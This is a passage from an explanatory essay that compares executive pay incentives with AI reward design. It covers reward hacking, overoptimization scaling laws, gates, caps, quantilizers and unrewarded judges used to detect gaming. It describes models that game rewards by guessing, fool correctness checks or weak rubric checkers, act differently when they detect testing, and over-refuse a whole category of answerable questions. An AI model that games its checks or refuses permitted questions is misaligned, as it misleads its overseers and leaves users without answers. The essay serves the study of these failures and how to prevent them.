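AI developers also have to decide how to combine rewards for different qualities, such as correctness and brevity. Suppose a serious attempt at a mathematics problem is correct 60% of the time but always long, while a guess is short but never correct. If correctness and brevity each earn 1 point, the attempt earns 0.6 points on average and the guess earns 1, so training favours guessing.

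Halving the reward for brevity lowers the score for guessing to 0.5, which is low enough for this problem. On a harder problem that the model solves only 30% of the time, guessing still scores higher than trying to solve it. Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct lowers the score for guessing to zero on both problems.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of gate on mathematics and programming tasks. In one experiment, a model trained on the sum of the two rewards solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 58% for a model trained with the gate. The gated model's answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained only for correctness. Lowering the weight on the easier reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

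These results support gates in AI more strongly than the pay studies support them for executives. But a gate depends on the check behind it. A model that can fool the correctness test gets through, just as a mining executive who hides the eleventh injury keeps the bonus. *IR³* (2026) proposes limiting gaming directly with a penalty that increases when estimated gaming passes a ceiling and relaxes when it falls, but this also depends on recognising the gaming.

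Rubrics divide a good answer into criteria, such as naming a drug and warning about its side effects. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak checker often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. The researchers measured how often the checker newly marked a criterion as met and all three judges on the stronger panel disagreed with it, as a share of all newly met criteria. For medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak checker. With a stronger checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

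A stronger checker did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges asked only to pick the better answer chose the original model's. Training had made answers more complete but less factually accurate, relevant and concise. The multitask model predicts this result, because most of the reward came from including the right content and little from avoiding mistakes.

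### How hard to pursue a score

A board can limit gaming by capping a bonus or making it less sensitive to results. The closest AI experiments measure what happens as a model is optimized more strongly for an imperfect score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated many answers to each question and picked the one that a smaller reward model scored highest. As the number of answers increased, the true score first rose and then fell. It followed this curve:

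R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in the true score, and α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how different the chosen answers are from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for the best of n answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Number of answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true score |
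|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks when d is α/(2β), or 2 in this example. A high score usually indicates a good answer when there are few to choose from, but with tens of thousands, the top-scoring answer is more likely to exploit an error in the reward model. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

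*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a theory in which the KL divergence that a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Leaving constants aside, doubling the limit for a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons would take 100 million comparisons. The paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the formula closely. More data therefore helps make a score safe to pursue, but the amount needed quickly becomes very large.

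Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which works somewhat like a manager's dislike of effort. Halving the reward then doubles the penalty's relative weight, so weaker incentives do have an effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not produce a better true score at a given distance from the original model.

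*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested caps more directly. Gaming fell when the reward had a fixed ceiling, and also when the reward followed a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. After an adjustment for length, answers from the model trained on that curve beat the original model's in 71% of comparisons, while answers from a model trained with no limit on the reward won 0.1%.

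One form of cap limited each reward to within one standard deviation of the running average, and the resulting model won no comparisons. The researchers do not single out a cause, but a cap tied to the average rises as scores rise, so it may not have restrained the model for long.

A fixed cap may suit AI training better than executive pay. Executives who have reached the cap can save profit for next year, but a model that answers separate questions has nothing to carry forward. An AI agent scored every month on the same business could save profit for later, as an executive can. The benefit of the curve was smaller with the training method that compares each attempt with the average for its group.

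### Choosing at random among good options

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit the pursuit of a score, called a quantilizer. It ranks a trusted set of options by score and picks at random from the best part of the ranking instead of always taking the highest-scoring option.

Suppose one of 1,000 options is disastrous, but a flaw in the score ranks it first. A system that always takes the top option will choose it every time, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the 100 top-scoring options will choose it 1% of the time. Picking at random from the top-scoring tenth makes any option at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from the whole trusted set.

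*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The approach works only if rotten apples are rare, and the essay raises the question of where a trusted set would come from. If 100 of the 1,000 options were disastrous and all scored highly, picking from the top-scoring 100 would give no protection.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that this kind of limit is probably not worthwhile, because it weakens a system's planning on every task. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) suggests a more selective limit. The system first lowers the scores of answers unlike those the model normally gives, because the reward model is least reliable on them, and then picks the highest-scoring answer.

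Limiting how hard an AI optimizes and improving the measure it optimizes cannot replace each other. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that weaker optimization does not fix an unreliable reward, and that a reshaped reward still fails under very strong optimization.

### Checks that earn no reward

Wells Fargo's deposit rate was a useful warning sign as long as bonuses didn't depend on it, and AI researchers use measures left out of the reward in the same way. The separate programming tests showed that MONA produced better programs despite earning lower rewards, and the outside medical benchmark showed a decline that did not appear in the training score.

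*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model is gaming its reward. Every 20 training steps, two AI judges grade the same answers. The first judge's scores are used as the reward. The second judge is a stronger model from a different family, and its scores are used only for comparison. If the first judge's scores rise much faster than the second's, the model is probably learning to score well with the first judge rather than to give better answers.

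The second judge must not share the first one's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues had trained their main evaluator on the same data as their reward models and worried that it might make the same mistakes, so they added a second evaluator with different training. Developers also weaken a check each time they use it to choose between versions of a model. Using it to pick one of five saved versions weakens it far less than training a model to score well on it for thousands of steps, but a developer who tries hundreds of versions and keeps the highest scorer has turned the check into a target.

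A measure that carries no reward is easier to protect from gaming in AI than in a company. Managers can guess that their board cares about a figure even if no bonus depends on it, whereas a score that is never used in training cannot directly shape the model. The model may still behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

An average can still hide serious damage. In Yue and Vance's experiments, for every 100 new questions, models trained with strict AI judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, while comparison models trained with random rejections refused 26.6. These similar totals hid the fact that the first group had stopped answering almost all questions in one category. Wells Fargo's satisfaction surveys failed in a similar way. A useful check therefore has to report results separately for each kind of question or customer.
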